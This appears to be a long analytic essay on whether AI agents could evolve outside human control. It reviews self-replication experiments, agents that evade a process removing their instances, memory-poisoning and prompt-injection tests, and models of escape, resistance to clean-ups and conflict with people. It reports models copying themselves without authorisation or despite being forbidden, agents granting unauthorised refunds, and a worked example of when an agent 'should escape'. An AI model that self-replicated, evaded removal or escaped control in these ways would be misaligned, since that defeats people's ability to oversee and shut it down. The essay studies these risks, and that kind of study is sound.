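An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. Pilgrim and colleagues then applied one of two rules:

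- In the accuracy condition, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500 units, and writing was free.
- In the token condition, wrong answers brought no fine, but the agent paid one unit for every token it wrote. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

An agent left the population when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts knew about the payments. The agents also had no memory and never learned whether their answers were right, so they could not have worked out a strategy.

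A third, neutral condition had no money in it. In each round the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of others, also chosen at random. Any change in this condition would come from the way that Claude rewrites prompts, or from chance, and not from selection. There were ten runs of each condition, with these average results:

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
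|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

When errors were penalized, the agents became accurate. When only writing was penalized, they wrote about half as much and got nine in ten answers wrong, although wrong answers were not rewarded. Selection for short answers also lowered accuracy because Claude does this sort of arithmetic much better when it writes out the steps. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The link was about as strong in the neutral condition, so it was a property of the model and not a result of selection.

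The evolved prompts show the mechanism. Late in the accuracy runs, prompts told agents to work "step by step" and double-check their calculations. Late in the token runs, one prompt began "You are a silent calculator", and another contained "Silence is mandatory".

The pressure was so strong because of the payment rules. Under the accuracy rule, an agent breaks even if it gets 80 per cent of its answers right. At the starting accuracy of 37 per cent, it loses about 215 units a round and goes bankrupt after about five rounds. Under the token rule, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens, and the average agent was still losing 60 units a round at the end of the experiment. On average, almost two agents went bankrupt per round in the token condition and fewer than one in the accuracy condition. In eight of the ten token runs, but in none of the neutral runs, every agent in the final population descended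 from a single founder.

### How much of the change was selection

Selection may not explain all of the improvement in the accuracy market. In the neutral condition, which had no selection, average accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. This rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but Pilgrim and colleagues can't rule out that Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate whenever it rewrites them, which would improve the arithmetic. In the Price equation, that part of the improvement would belong to the transmission term.

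They therefore compared the last round of each market with the last round of the neutral runs. Agents in the accuracy condition were significantly more accurate than neutral agents, but did not write significantly more. Agents in the token condition were significantly less accurate and wrote significantly less. Three of the four changes can therefore be attributed to selection, including the collapse in accuracy in the token condition, which happened despite any tendency of the rewriting to improve accuracy.

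Pilgrim and colleagues list several other limits. They used one model and one kind of task, and they adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot study. The agents did not trade or communicate. The two markets differed in two ways, since one fined errors and the other charged for tokens, and no market did both. The researchers compare the set-up to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness, and present it as one demonstration that evolution of this kind can occur.

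By Boudry and Friederich's definition, these agents were domesticated, because the researchers' program controlled every copy. They still evolved a trait that no buyer of arithmetic would want. Boudry and Friederich could fairly answer that the buyer in the token market was absurdly careless, since nobody who checked the sums would keep paying for them. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that bad agents are less likely to succeed where people check the work, but they point out that people often can't or don't check it.

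Suppose a market charges an agent one unit per token and fines it 500 units for each error that is caught. A wordy agent like those at the end of the accuracy runs writes 443 tokens and is wrong 6 per cent of the time, while a terse one like those at the end of the token runs writes 160 and is wrong 90 per cent of the time. The wordy agent does better only if checks catch more than about 67 per cent of errors. With a fine of 5,000 units, catching about 7 per cent is enough. Heavy penalties can therefore make up for patchy checking, but not for faults that no check ever finds.

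The experiment shows unwanted evolution in language-model agents, but not a persistence drive. The agents did not know that they could go bankrupt, and they could avoid it only by answering as their prompts led them to. Only a few lines of prompts persisted. Pilgrim and colleagues note that cheap agents with useless answers resemble the selfish agents that Hendrycks describes, though none of them was pursuing an interest of its own. Testing for a drive would require giving the agents information about their balances and some means of affecting their own survival, then seeing whether selection favoured prompts that used both.

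### Competition without selection between agents

Pilgrim and colleagues describe two other experiments that found worse behaviour under competition, but through different mechanisms. El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for an audience's approval, and the models' harmful behaviour also increased. Ying and colleagues (2026) had agents bid against one another for contracts. The agents reviewed their performance and rewrote their own instructions, and they began to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

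Neither study used selection between agents. Training changed the models in the first, and each agent changed itself in the second. The studies support Hendrycks's claim that competition can reward deception, but they are not evidence that deceptive agents would displace honest ones in a population. An agent that learns to exaggerate to win work may also have arrived at that strategy by reasoning, which the agents in the arithmetic market could not have done.

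In an earlier study that did select between agents, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language-model agents play a game in which they could give resources to one another. After each of ten generations, the higher-scoring half survived and passed on advice to new agents. Cooperation increased among agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5 and decreased with GPT-4o. Because the study had no neutral condition, its results don't show how much of the change came from selection and how much from the models' habits when they write new strategies. But the increase among the Claude agents suggests that selection doesn't always push agents towards selfishness.

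## Selection outside human control

No agent in the arithmetic market could copy itself, and Pilgrim and colleagues could have shut down the whole market by closing one program. Nobody can do that in an ecosystem scenario, where agents spread through an open environment.

### What an agent would need

For a population of agents to evolve like this, four things have to happen:

1. An agent obtains computing power that nobody promptly takes away.
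2. It starts a working copy of itself there.
3. The copy inherits changes that the agent has picked up, and some of these affect how well it spreads.
4. Agents make copies faster than people remove them.

Running a large model costs money every hour, so an agent outside human control would need a steady income, a careless owner or somebody else's machines. The skills involved are mostly ordinary. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point out that a system that gets better at writing code might also write code to replicate itself.

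*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers cannot evolve into humanity's successors unless they learn to replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it. It adds that self-improvement is not replication. An agent that rewrites its own code a hundred times is still one agent. But uncontrolled evolution does not require complete independence from human help. City rats live on human food in human buildings, but people do not direct their evolution. Agents could likewise evolve outside human control while depending on data centres that people run.

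The fourth requirement is about numbers. Suppose that making a copy takes four steps, each of which succeeds 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All four then succeed about 13 per cent of the time. If an agent makes one attempt a week and people remove 20 per cent of agents each week, an agent lasts five weeks on average and leaves about 0.65 copies. Because this is less than one, the line dies out. If each step succeeds 70 per cent of the time, the agent leaves 1.2 copies and the line can grow. If people then remove 40 per cent a week, the number falls to 0.6 and the line dies out again. (All these figures are invented.)

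Even a line of escaped agents that is going to die out can first produce a descendant able to start a growing one. At 0.65 copies per agent, an escaped agent has about 1.8 descendants on average before its line ends. At 0.95, it has 19. If one descendant in a hundred carries a change that lifts copies per agent above one, a hundred separate escapes will produce about two such changes at the lower rate and 19 at the higher. So a population can be close to uncontrolled evolution even when every escaped line so far has died out.

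### Inherited improvements and borrowed parts

An animal that learns to open a latch does not pass the skill on through its genes, so its young have to learn it themselves. *Instrumental succession* explains that biologists call the inheritance of traits acquired during life Lamarckian, in contrast to Darwinian inheritance, which excludes them. An AI agent that finds out how to keep a server account open, however, can write the method into a memory file, and every copy that loads the file starts with it.

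Müller and colleagues think this could make AI evolve much faster than living things do. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institution, evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming".

Agents can also take ready-made parts from elsewhere. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes two routes from Müller and colleagues' paper: merging models, and borrowing public code much as bacteria borrow genes. Open Forum gives the example of a model that finds and adds the code it needs to replicate. Such a model would meet the second requirement even if its ancestors had not evolved the ability over many generations.

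Evasion can spread much faster when agents share it. In the earlier example, evasive agents took about 180 periods to go from 0.1 per cent of the population to half, because they spread only by surviving longer and being copied more often than the others. Suppose instead that agents learn evasion from a useful note, and that each agent with the note shows it to one randomly chosen agent per period, which adopts it. By a rough calculation, the note then reaches half the population in about ten periods, even if nobody removes or copies any agents.

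Speed doesn't guarantee improvement, though, because an agent can record a false lesson or adopt a harmful component. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities. They gave agents built on 11 models a memory of past actions and the feedback on them, then checked how safely the agents answered a new request. In customer service, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 0–10 per cent to 90–100 per cent for ten of the models, and stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents had picked up shortcuts that were associated with past success, such as offering refunds they had no authority to give. When agents searched for public code to help with a task and found a repository with malicious code hidden in it, they adopted it in 82 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

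An explicit safety reminder cut the second figure to about 3 per cent for two models but hardly changed it for three others. Neither experiment involved selection between agents, but they show that an agent's descendants could inherit bad habits and hidden content along with useful methods.

A third experiment had a more encouraging result. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could read posts and rewrite the files containing their core instructions. Some models barely changed these files, but one, MiniMax-M2.1, rewrote them extensively. The researchers then gave one of its rewritten files to four models and tested each on 30 web pages with hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. The hijacking succeeded in 35 of 120 attempts with the models' original files and in 24 with the rewritten file.

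Liu and colleagues attribute this to the unusual amount of talk about security on Moltbook, which they think came largely from people. The test was small and covered only one file, but it is a case of agents picking up traits in an open environment with no breeder choosing the traits. Which traits spread depends on which are available to pick up, and here the result was slightly safer agents.

### What tests of self-copying have found

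Researchers have mostly tested the second requirement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that success on component tasks of self-copying had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in controlled settings. But an agent must complete every component to copy itself, and in the four-step example, 60 per cent success at each step gave only 13 per cent overall. Because the success rates multiply, modest further gains on the components could raise the overall rate a lot, especially for an agent that can retry a failed step.

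Müller and colleagues cite two other studies in which AI systems made complete copies of themselves. In the first, by Pan and colleagues (2025), the systems did so without an explicit prompt. In the second, a 2026 preprint titled *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, models made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them.

Liu and colleagues' experiment says more about the fourth requirement, because something kept removing the copies. Each agent ran as a service on a group of machines, with instructions to keep the service available, while an automatic process repeatedly cut the number of running instances. An agent could start more instances inside the same service, where the process would cut them too, or it could set up an independent copy that the process did not touch. Of the 21 model variants, 18 started at least one new instance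 in some of their runs, but only seven ever set up an independent copy. These are some of the results:

| Model | Runs with a new instance | Runs with an independent copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0% |

Mistral Small copied itself every time but achieved nothing by it. Other agents made too many copies. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up an independent copy, detected that the original service was still shrinking, apparently treated this as a failure and set up another. Selection would favour this behaviour in an open environment where nobody removed the extra copies, even though a person would call it a mistake.

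In an earlier experiment in the same series, larger models copied themselves more readily than smaller ones in the same family, although some very capable models stayed within their limits. Threats of shutdown could make agents copy themselves even when forbidden to.

These results come from models released between 2024 and mid-2025, so they probably understate what current models could do. But the researchers had made the job easier by giving the agents computing power and permission to start programs. The agents' assigned task was to keep the service running, so their persistence is not evidence of a drive to persist. In the successful run that Liu and colleagues describe in detail, the new copy used the same stored software as the old one, so selection would have had no variation to act on.

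A single successful copy therefore does not demonstrate selection. To do that, a study would have to follow copies of copies over several generations, find differences that later copies inherit, and show that some variants spread because of those differences. None of these self-copying tests did this.

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 did not show selection outside human control either. In an investigation published in August, METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Nobody has shown that some variants outlasted others and passed on what had helped them.

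### How near is it?

Müller and colleagues think the copying so far matters, even though evolution did not cause it, because it "allows for a transition to the ecosystem scenario" and because the models are improving at what they call an alarming rate. In July 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which had published "Evolvable AI", carried an exchange between them and Boudry. In his letter, *Domesticated, Not Feral*, Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but calls their assessment of how close it is "overstated". He had argued this at more length in an essay, a version of which appeared in Quillette in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*.

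Part of the dispute is about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a changed version and tests the new agent on programming problems. The agents' ability to write code also affects how well they improve themselves, and Müller and colleagues see this as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the programming problems, and that success on them largely decides which agents have offspring. None of the agents reproduces in the wild. He is right about this case because, although the Darwin Gödel Machine passes on changes very well, its agents don't find their own computing power and its owners can switch it off.

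A better example from Müller and colleagues is models with open weights, which anyone can download, copy and modify. These models have no central breeder. Users, hobbyists and competitors all select for what they like, and Müller and colleagues write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". They add that a platform might select for engagement, or for getting past filters, even if the original developer selected for docility.

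Boudry answers that selection by many people without a central plan is still breeding, as when thousands of farmers produced the crop varieties of the Middle Ages. Those farmers wanted different things, and he thinks such variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type. This reply works well for traits that breeders choose, but less well for traits that help a model under every breeder. A model that is easy to copy and awkward to remove has an advantage with all hobbyists, even if they disagree about everything else. Developers who regret releasing a model also can't recall the copies, whereas a farmer can get rid of an unwanted cow.

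One reader of Boudry's essay supported him with a different argument, comparing escaped AI agents to feral animals rather than wild ones. Wild animals have never been under human control, while feral animals descend from ones that were, and feral dogs still wag their tails. Escaped agents should likewise keep much of the docility that developers had trained into them. They probably would at first. But inherited traits tend to decay when selection doesn't maintain them, as the facts in Hintze's experiment did. Selection might even remove docility, since agents that obey a request to stop would be the first to disappear.

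#### Precaution

The reply opens with the precautionary principle, stated in the 1992 Rio Declaration, that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against damage that might be serious or irreversible. Müller and colleagues argue that experts disagree about evolvable AI, but that their predictions range as far as the collapse of human society. They conclude that the only acceptable course is to address the risks according to the worst outcome in that range.

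This goes well beyond the declaration, which rules out one excuse for delay and calls for cost-effective measures. The declaration does not require planning for the worst outcome that some expert believes in, and a government that did so for every technology would ban many of them. The weaker principle is enough to support most of what the two sides want. Boudry thinks that AI agents that replicate themselves in the wild should probably be banned, and he finds it plausible that some will eventually get loose, by accident or because somebody releases them. The disagreement about timing matters more for deciding how much useful research a rule may restrict, which is one reason Rana and Singh want measurable thresholds.

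Müller and colleagues also find it alarming that their "intuition" converges with that of Hendrycks, whom they describe as a top expert on AI safety. This agreement is weak evidence, because they cite his paper and use its arguments, so the intuitions aren't independent. They also state in the title of their reply that the threat is too grave to be left to intuition.

Their better argument is that self-accelerating feedback makes the timing hard to predict, so nobody should be very confident about it. That applies to Boudry's "not yet" as much as to their own alarm. "Evolvable AI" ends with a similar warning. In 1933 Lord Rutherford dismissed getting energy from the transmutation of atoms as "moonshine", and on the same day the physicist Leó Szilárd wrote down the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. However, experts have been right about most of the ideas they dismissed in this way.

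#### The Wuhan comparison

In "Evolvable AI", Müller and colleagues warned that the world may be close to a "Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry finds this overblown because the virus that causes COVID-19 came from a lineage that selection in bats and other animals had shaped for transmission over hundreds of millions of years, while AI systems have no such history. Even if the virus escaped from a laboratory, he adds, it would have been only a few mutations away from one that had already spread successfully in the wild. He reads the comparison as a concession that the dangerous design work takes place in the wild and over evolutionary time.

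Müller and colleagues reply that he misread them. They agree with him about the virus's history and accept that AI "may just be at the first steps". The similarity they had in mind is that scientists already knew every conceivable route by which a new disease could pass from animals to people, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes.

Read this way, the comparison is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it no longer supports the claim that the moment is close. "Wuhan moment" was a poor phrase for a warning about regulation.

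Boudry's objection also has a weakness. Only a long evolutionary history could have given the virus the ability to enter a cell and copy itself, but a language model gets the ability to write code and operate a computer from months of training. Evolution would only have to adjust an agent that was already capable, perhaps by raising its average number of surviving copies from 0.95 to 1.05. No one knows how long that would take, but the virus's hundreds of millions of years are a poor guide.

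### Computer viruses as a precedent

Boudry thinks that if some agents did escape human control, they would be very hard to eradicate. He accepts the explanation in "Evolvable AI" that any containment measure that is not fully effective selects for agents that can evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

The effect can be dramatic. Suppose there are a million escaped agents, of which 100 are resistant, and that each clean-up removes 99 per cent of ordinary agents but only half of the resistant ones. If no agent copies itself in the meantime, the expected numbers are:

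| Clean-ups | Ordinary agents | Resistant agents | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 9,999 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 20% |
| 3 | 1 | 12.5 | 93% |

Three clean-ups remove all but about 13 of the million agents, and nearly all of the survivors are resistant. Finding a second method that works on these would end the outbreak, but if people stop trying, the survivors will multiply into a population that is harder to remove.

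Boudry expects an arms race without a permanent winner, like the one between malware and computer security. A new computer virus has an advantage until defenders recognise it, and some viruses change their own code to keep that advantage. But defenders catch up long before every computer is infected, and several decades of malware have produced no truly catastrophic outcome. He expects security experts to track down feral AIs in the same way, with help from docile ones.

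Computer worms, which spread from machine to machine without attaching themselves to another program, are evidence that copying alone does not lead to a takeover. Worms have repeatedly met three of the four requirements by getting computing power from other people's machines, making working copies of themselves, and, for a while, doing so faster than anyone removed them.

Computer viruses lacked heredity with useful variation. As Boudry and Friederich themselves note, most copy themselves but don't vary. Viruses that change their own code mostly change how it looks to a scanner rather than what it does, and new abilities come from a human programmer.

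Every copy of the WannaCry worm, which disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, shut itself down if it could reach a certain unregistered web address. The spread slowed abruptly after a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed the address and registered it. This worked because all the copies made the same check. In a population with inherited variation, a few copies might have lost the check and kept multiplying. The history of malware, though informative about how defenders cope with copies, is therefore weak evidence of how they would cope with evolution.

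Escaped agents would differ from worms in other ways too. A worm is tiny and can run on almost any computer, while a capable model needs expensive chips, which are fewer and easier to monitor, and whose owners would notice the bill. But a worm can do only what its author foresaw, whereas an agent might recognise that a method has stopped working and try another, or rent a machine openly and pay for it. Defenders would also have capable agents, as Boudry says, and those agents could use as many chips as their owners could afford.

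Whether defenders catch up in time depends on how quickly the agents multiply. If the population doubles every week, it will grow sixteenfold during a response that takes four weeks. If it doubles every day, it will run out of suitable chips long before the four weeks are over. Boudry thinks escaped AI could threaten humanity's existence only if one system improved itself so fast that it won permanently before anyone reacted. He finds this implausible because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey.

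However, as Boudry notes, selection on viruses acts on transmission, and harm to the host matters only so far as it affects transmission. Agents that need people to run the power stations and replace the chips would be in a similar position, and strains that wrecked their own data centres would not last. This would protect people only to the extent that the agents depended on them. Boudry also mentions an exception to his rule, the large animals that human hunters drove to extinction in the late Pleistocene. He attributes it to a contest between a uniquely intelligent species and several large and dumb ones, and says that feral AIs would have to compete with benign, domesticated AIs. His reassurance therefore depends more on the domesticated AIs staying loyal and being good enough to win than on the record of parasites and malware.

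## When persistence leads to conflict with people

A drive to persist need not harm anyone. Suppose an agent translates old letters for a museum, pays for one small server out of its fees and wants only to continue this way. People would come into conflict with it only if they needed the server for something else or wanted to shut down or change the agent. Even then, it could do little while the museum controlled the power supply.

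Hendrycks attributes the danger of evolved agents to selfish traits. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao reject this explanation in "Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous", a 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science*. There are good reasons to reject it. An agent that shuts itself down to free computing power for its copies is unselfish in the everyday sense, but a thousand such agents could be harder to control than a thousand that act alone, because they would help one another evade a clean-up program. Hendrycks's technical definition of selfishness does cover these agents, but it also covers the museum's agent if a translator lost a job to it, so it doesn't separate the agents that people should worry about from the rest.

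*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that AI becomes submissive because people select it for usefulness, and that nobody should therefore worry about AI systems wanting to dominate humanity. On this account the real danger is sycophancy, such as a chatbot that confirms people's unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy feelings until they become more extreme. Such an agent would harm its users without coming into conflict with them, since they like it and keep it running. The argument doesn't cover agents that spread where nobody is selecting for usefulness.

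### What turns a drive into a conflict

Whether agents compete with people for resources depends partly on what they are trying to preserve. An agent that wants to keep one copy running needs a fixed amount of power, which a rich society can easily spare. A lineage under selection needs a growing amount, because variants that make more copies crowd out variants that stop at one. Suppose a region's grid can supply 100 megawatts, of which people use 60, and that agents use one megawatt and double their use every year. The agents would use 32 megawatts after five years and need 64 after six, when only 40 are spare. If the grid were ten times as large and people still used 60 megawatts, the shortage would come just four years later.

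Attempts to stop or alter an agent cause conflict only if they threaten something the agent values. An agent that wants its own process to keep running may not mind being retrained, but one that wants to keep its present goals will, even if it would accept being replaced by another agent with the same goals.

An agent may also act before anyone has tried to stop it. Suppose it values staying in operation at 100, and escaping human control for good would leave it with 70. If it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that people will shut it down, staying is worth 80 on average, so it stays. If it raises its estimate to 50 per cent, staying is worth only 50, and it should escape. People who threaten an agent because they fear it might escape can therefore give it a reason to escape, unless they also make escape more difficult.

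An agent that depends on people has to consider how a conflict with them would affect its own supplies. Boudry's reassurance that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction rests on this dependence.

### How much harm a parasite should do

A parasite can do a great deal of harm without making its host extinct, and biologists have a standard model of how much harm selection favours. Let *m* be the rate at which hosts die from other causes, *v* the extra death rate that the parasite causes (its virulence), and *b*(*v*) the rate at which an infected host infects others. An infected host lives for 1/(*m* + *v*) on average, so the number of new infections it causes is

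*R* = *b*(*v*)/(*m* + *v*).

Selection favours the strain with the highest *R*. If harming the host did nothing to help the parasite spread, the best strain would be harmless. But a parasite uses the host's resources to copy itself, so *b* usually rises with *v*, though with diminishing returns.

Suppose *b* is proportional to the square root of *v*. For each unit of a small increase in *v*, *b* then rises by a fraction 1/(2*v*) and the host's life shortens by a fraction 1/(*m* + *v*). The gain and the loss are equal when *m* + *v* = 2*v*, so the best *v* equals *m*. The most successful strain therefore doubles its hosts' death rate, which halves their remaining life.

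The hosts could be companies, and the parasites agents that run on their computers. If 10 per cent of companies would fail each year anyway, the model gives these figures:

| Extra failures per year (*v*) | Average life of an infected company | New infections, compared with the best strain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 0% |
| 0.025 | 8 years | 80% |
| 0.1 | 5 years | 100% |
| 0.4 | 2 years | 80% |
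| 1 | 11 months | 57% |

Selection works against both the gentlest and the most destructive strains. How much harm it favours depends on how quickly the returns diminish. If *b* is proportional to *v* raised to a power *a* between 0 and 1, the best *v* for the parasite is *am*/(1 − *a*). This is a quarter of *m* when *a* is 0.2 and nine times *m* when *a* is 0.9, in which case the average company lasts one year instead of ten. If *b* is directly proportional to *v*, more harm is always better for the parasite.

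What happened to rabbits in Australia roughly matches the model's prediction. The authorities released the myxoma virus in 1950 to reduce the rabbit population, and the first strain killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Milder strains soon became more common, but the most common one still killed most infected rabbits.

The model also assumes that each strain bears the consequences of the harm it does. This may not be true of AI agents, which is a serious weakness in the comparison with parasites. If several strains share one company's computers, a strain that holds back leaves more for the others. If all of them depend on the same national grid, a strain that damages the grid hurts its rivals as much as itself, so selection between them doesn't penalise it. Unlike parasites, capable agents might foresee the damage and agree to prevent it, but their restraint would come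 from planning rather than selection.

### Agents that can outlive their hosts

A parasite that kills its host normally loses its means of spreading, and this is the only source of restraint in the model. Suppose instead that the agents can go on spreading at the same rate for *T* years after a company fails, on servers that they have rented for themselves. The number of new infections becomes

*R* = *b*(*v*) × [1/(*m* + *v*) + *T*].

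Under the same square-root rule, with *m* still at 0.1, the best *v* is 0.1 when *T* is zero, and an infected company lasts five years. If *T* is one year, gradual selection from mild strains settles at a *v* of about 0.18, and the company lasts 3.6 years. Once *T* exceeds 1/(8*m*), which is 1.25 years here, selection never settles, and every increase in harm helps the agents spread. So the restraint can disappear long before agents are fully independent of people.

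AI lineages now depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Agents that could buy these anywhere would still need people, but not any particular company or country, so they could ruin many of the companies and countries they relied on and carry on. If they had machines to do the mining, building and repairs, even a general collapse of human society would not stop them.

Independent agents would not necessarily seek conflict with people. In the host-parasite model, parasites harm their hosts because exploiting them helps the parasites spread. Agents that gained nothing from exploiting people would have no such incentive, but they would also have no incentive to avoid harming them. If they needed land for solar panels, they could take people's farmland without any hostility.

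Coming from human society would not guarantee that agents were friendly to people. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey describes cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that escaped the animal in which they arose and now spread between animals. They have kept evolving as separate lineages, and they still harm the kind of animal they came from.

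### Kinship, repeated dealings and partner choice

Evolution also produces cooperation, most simply between relatives. A tendency to help a relative spreads if

*rB* > *C*,

where *C* is the cost to the helper, *B* is the benefit to the relative, and *r* is their relatedness, a measure of how much more likely the relative is than an average member of the population to carry the same tendency. Full siblings have an *r* of one half. In a population of many different agents, an agent and its exact copy have an *r* of nearly 1, so selection would favour giving up ten units of computing time to gain eleven for a copy. Between an agent and a person *r* is zero, and kinship gives the agent no reason to help, however large the benefit.

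Biologists developed this rule for random mutations, but AI systems may design their descendants deliberately, as *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* emphasises. An agent's successors could therefore inherit its abilities without its loyalties, which could help or harm people.

Repeated dealings can support cooperation between strangers. Suppose that an agent loses *C* in each round by helping a human partner and gains *B* from the partner's help, and that another round follows with probability *w*. If the agent cheats by not helping, the partner never helps again. An agent that always helps can expect to gain (*B* − *C*)/(1 − *w*) in total, while one that cheats gains *B* once and nothing afterwards, so helping is better when *wB* > *C*. If *B* is 5 and *C* is 1, the chance of another round has to exceed 20 per cent. But *B* falls as the agent comes to need people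 less. When *B* is 1.05, the chance has to exceed about 95 per cent, and when *B* is below 1, helping is never the better choice.

Partner choice can work even if the same two parties never deal with each other again. A customer who hears that an agent pads its bills can hire a different one, so agents benefit from a good reputation. This works only if people can tell which agents are honest and if people still have something agents want. If agents can also choose their partners, they may prefer to deal with one another. Rainey expects that independent AI lineages could develop interests different from people's, and that keeping the two aligned would require policing, sanctions or partner choice.

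In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), the recipient of a gift gained more than the giver lost, and whether giving became more common depended on the language model. Those models are now old, and a more basic limitation, as Pilgrim and colleagues point out, is that the agents knew the rules and could work out strategies, so selection may not have been the only cause of changes in their behaviour. Agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' own arithmetic market could not use such strategies, but they also had no dealings with one another, so the experiment could not show whether selection alone would make them cooperate.

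Even a clear result would show only that agents cooperate with each other. They could still treat people badly, and their cooperation would make them harder for people to resist.

### Humans and AI as one unit of selection

Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 that humans and AI might become a single evolutionary individual, on which selection acts as a unit. Their main precedent is the complex cell, which began as a partnership between two microbes. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they see: AI systems already influence people's choice of partner, their careers and their education, and people increasingly rely on AI for memory and decisions.

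An experiment in Rainey (2023), *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, shows how selection on a partnership can restrain one of the partners. Sixty wells each contained a mixture of green and red bacteria, and the green ones grew faster. Every 48 hours, the experimenters kept 30 of the mixtures and used samples from each to start two new ones. When they chose the 30 at random, the green bacteria had completely replaced the red after 35 rounds. When they chose the mixtures closest to half green and half red, both kinds survived, even though the green bacteria still grew faster within each well.

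Rainey thinks a society could set up similar selection on people and AI. A law might require everyone to have an AI device and to copy its contents to their children's devices. Pairs of people and devices would then vary, reproduce and pass on their features, and selection would favour the pairs that did best. The partners would become increasingly dependent on each other, until the arrangement no longer needed the law. He calls such a transition "imminently realizable" and worries that governments or religious groups could manipulate what the devices pass on.

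The law could come soon, but selection would act slowly. If people with a certain kind of device had 5 per cent more children per generation than everyone else, they would need about 94 generations to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half. That is more than two thousand years, whereas AI changes noticeably within months.

Selection on companies could be much faster. Companies compete, but they don't usually reproduce. Rainey suggests that this could change if a company's routines, knowledge and decision-making became part of a portable AI system. Somebody could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit staff and run a company much like the old one. Competition would favour the systems that produced the most successful copies, and those systems would probably hire and keep staff who obeyed them. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*,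 takes the proposal to mean that competition between cultures could also become a faster competition between hybrids of cultures and AI.

The parts of such a whole would lose much of their independence, as the parts have in every known transition of this kind. When two microbes formed the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondria, which supply energy and have lost most of their genes. Rainey warns that people could end up like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them.

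Hochberg is less worried. He told the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that the change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. But he is judging the result by how well the whole does. A person who can't change jobs or have children without an AI system's approval has lost something, even if the combination of human and AI lasts for a million years, because people, unlike mitochondria, have plans of their own. A whole that is good at persisting could also come into conflict with human members who wanted to leave.

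Hochberg and Rainey hope that studying past transitions will help people steer this one towards cooperation while preserving human agency, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). Rainey's 2026 paper sets out what a merger would require but does not predict one, as the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* makes clear. A merger would not necessarily create a single mind either. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (2026), Shi treats it as a separate question what would make the combination a cognitive individual.

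### Leaving peacefully

Agents that no longer needed people might go elsewhere, as Egan's Phites do. *Pan-Evo* (Sherwin, 2024) suggests that AI might do little harm to living things if both behave intelligently, because the two are suited to very different environments. Machines don't need air or food, and an airless place with constant sunlight might suit them better than a city.

But agents would need a way to get there, and until they left they would compete with people for power, chips and factories. They might also take valuable things with them, as the Phites took Daniel's crystals. If people expected this, they might try to stop the agents from leaving, and so cause a conflict neither side wanted.

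Selection causes a further difficulty because it acts on the agents that stay. Suppose 99 out of every 100 agents leave the Earth and the rest double in number every year. In less than seven years there will be as many agents as before, all descended from those that stayed. If the tendency to stay is heritable, fewer will leave next time. The Phites avoided this because they all lived on the same few crystals and left together. Agents spread across thousands of data centres probably could not do the same, so people would still have to control the ones that stayed.

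## Ways to stop selection from favouring persistence

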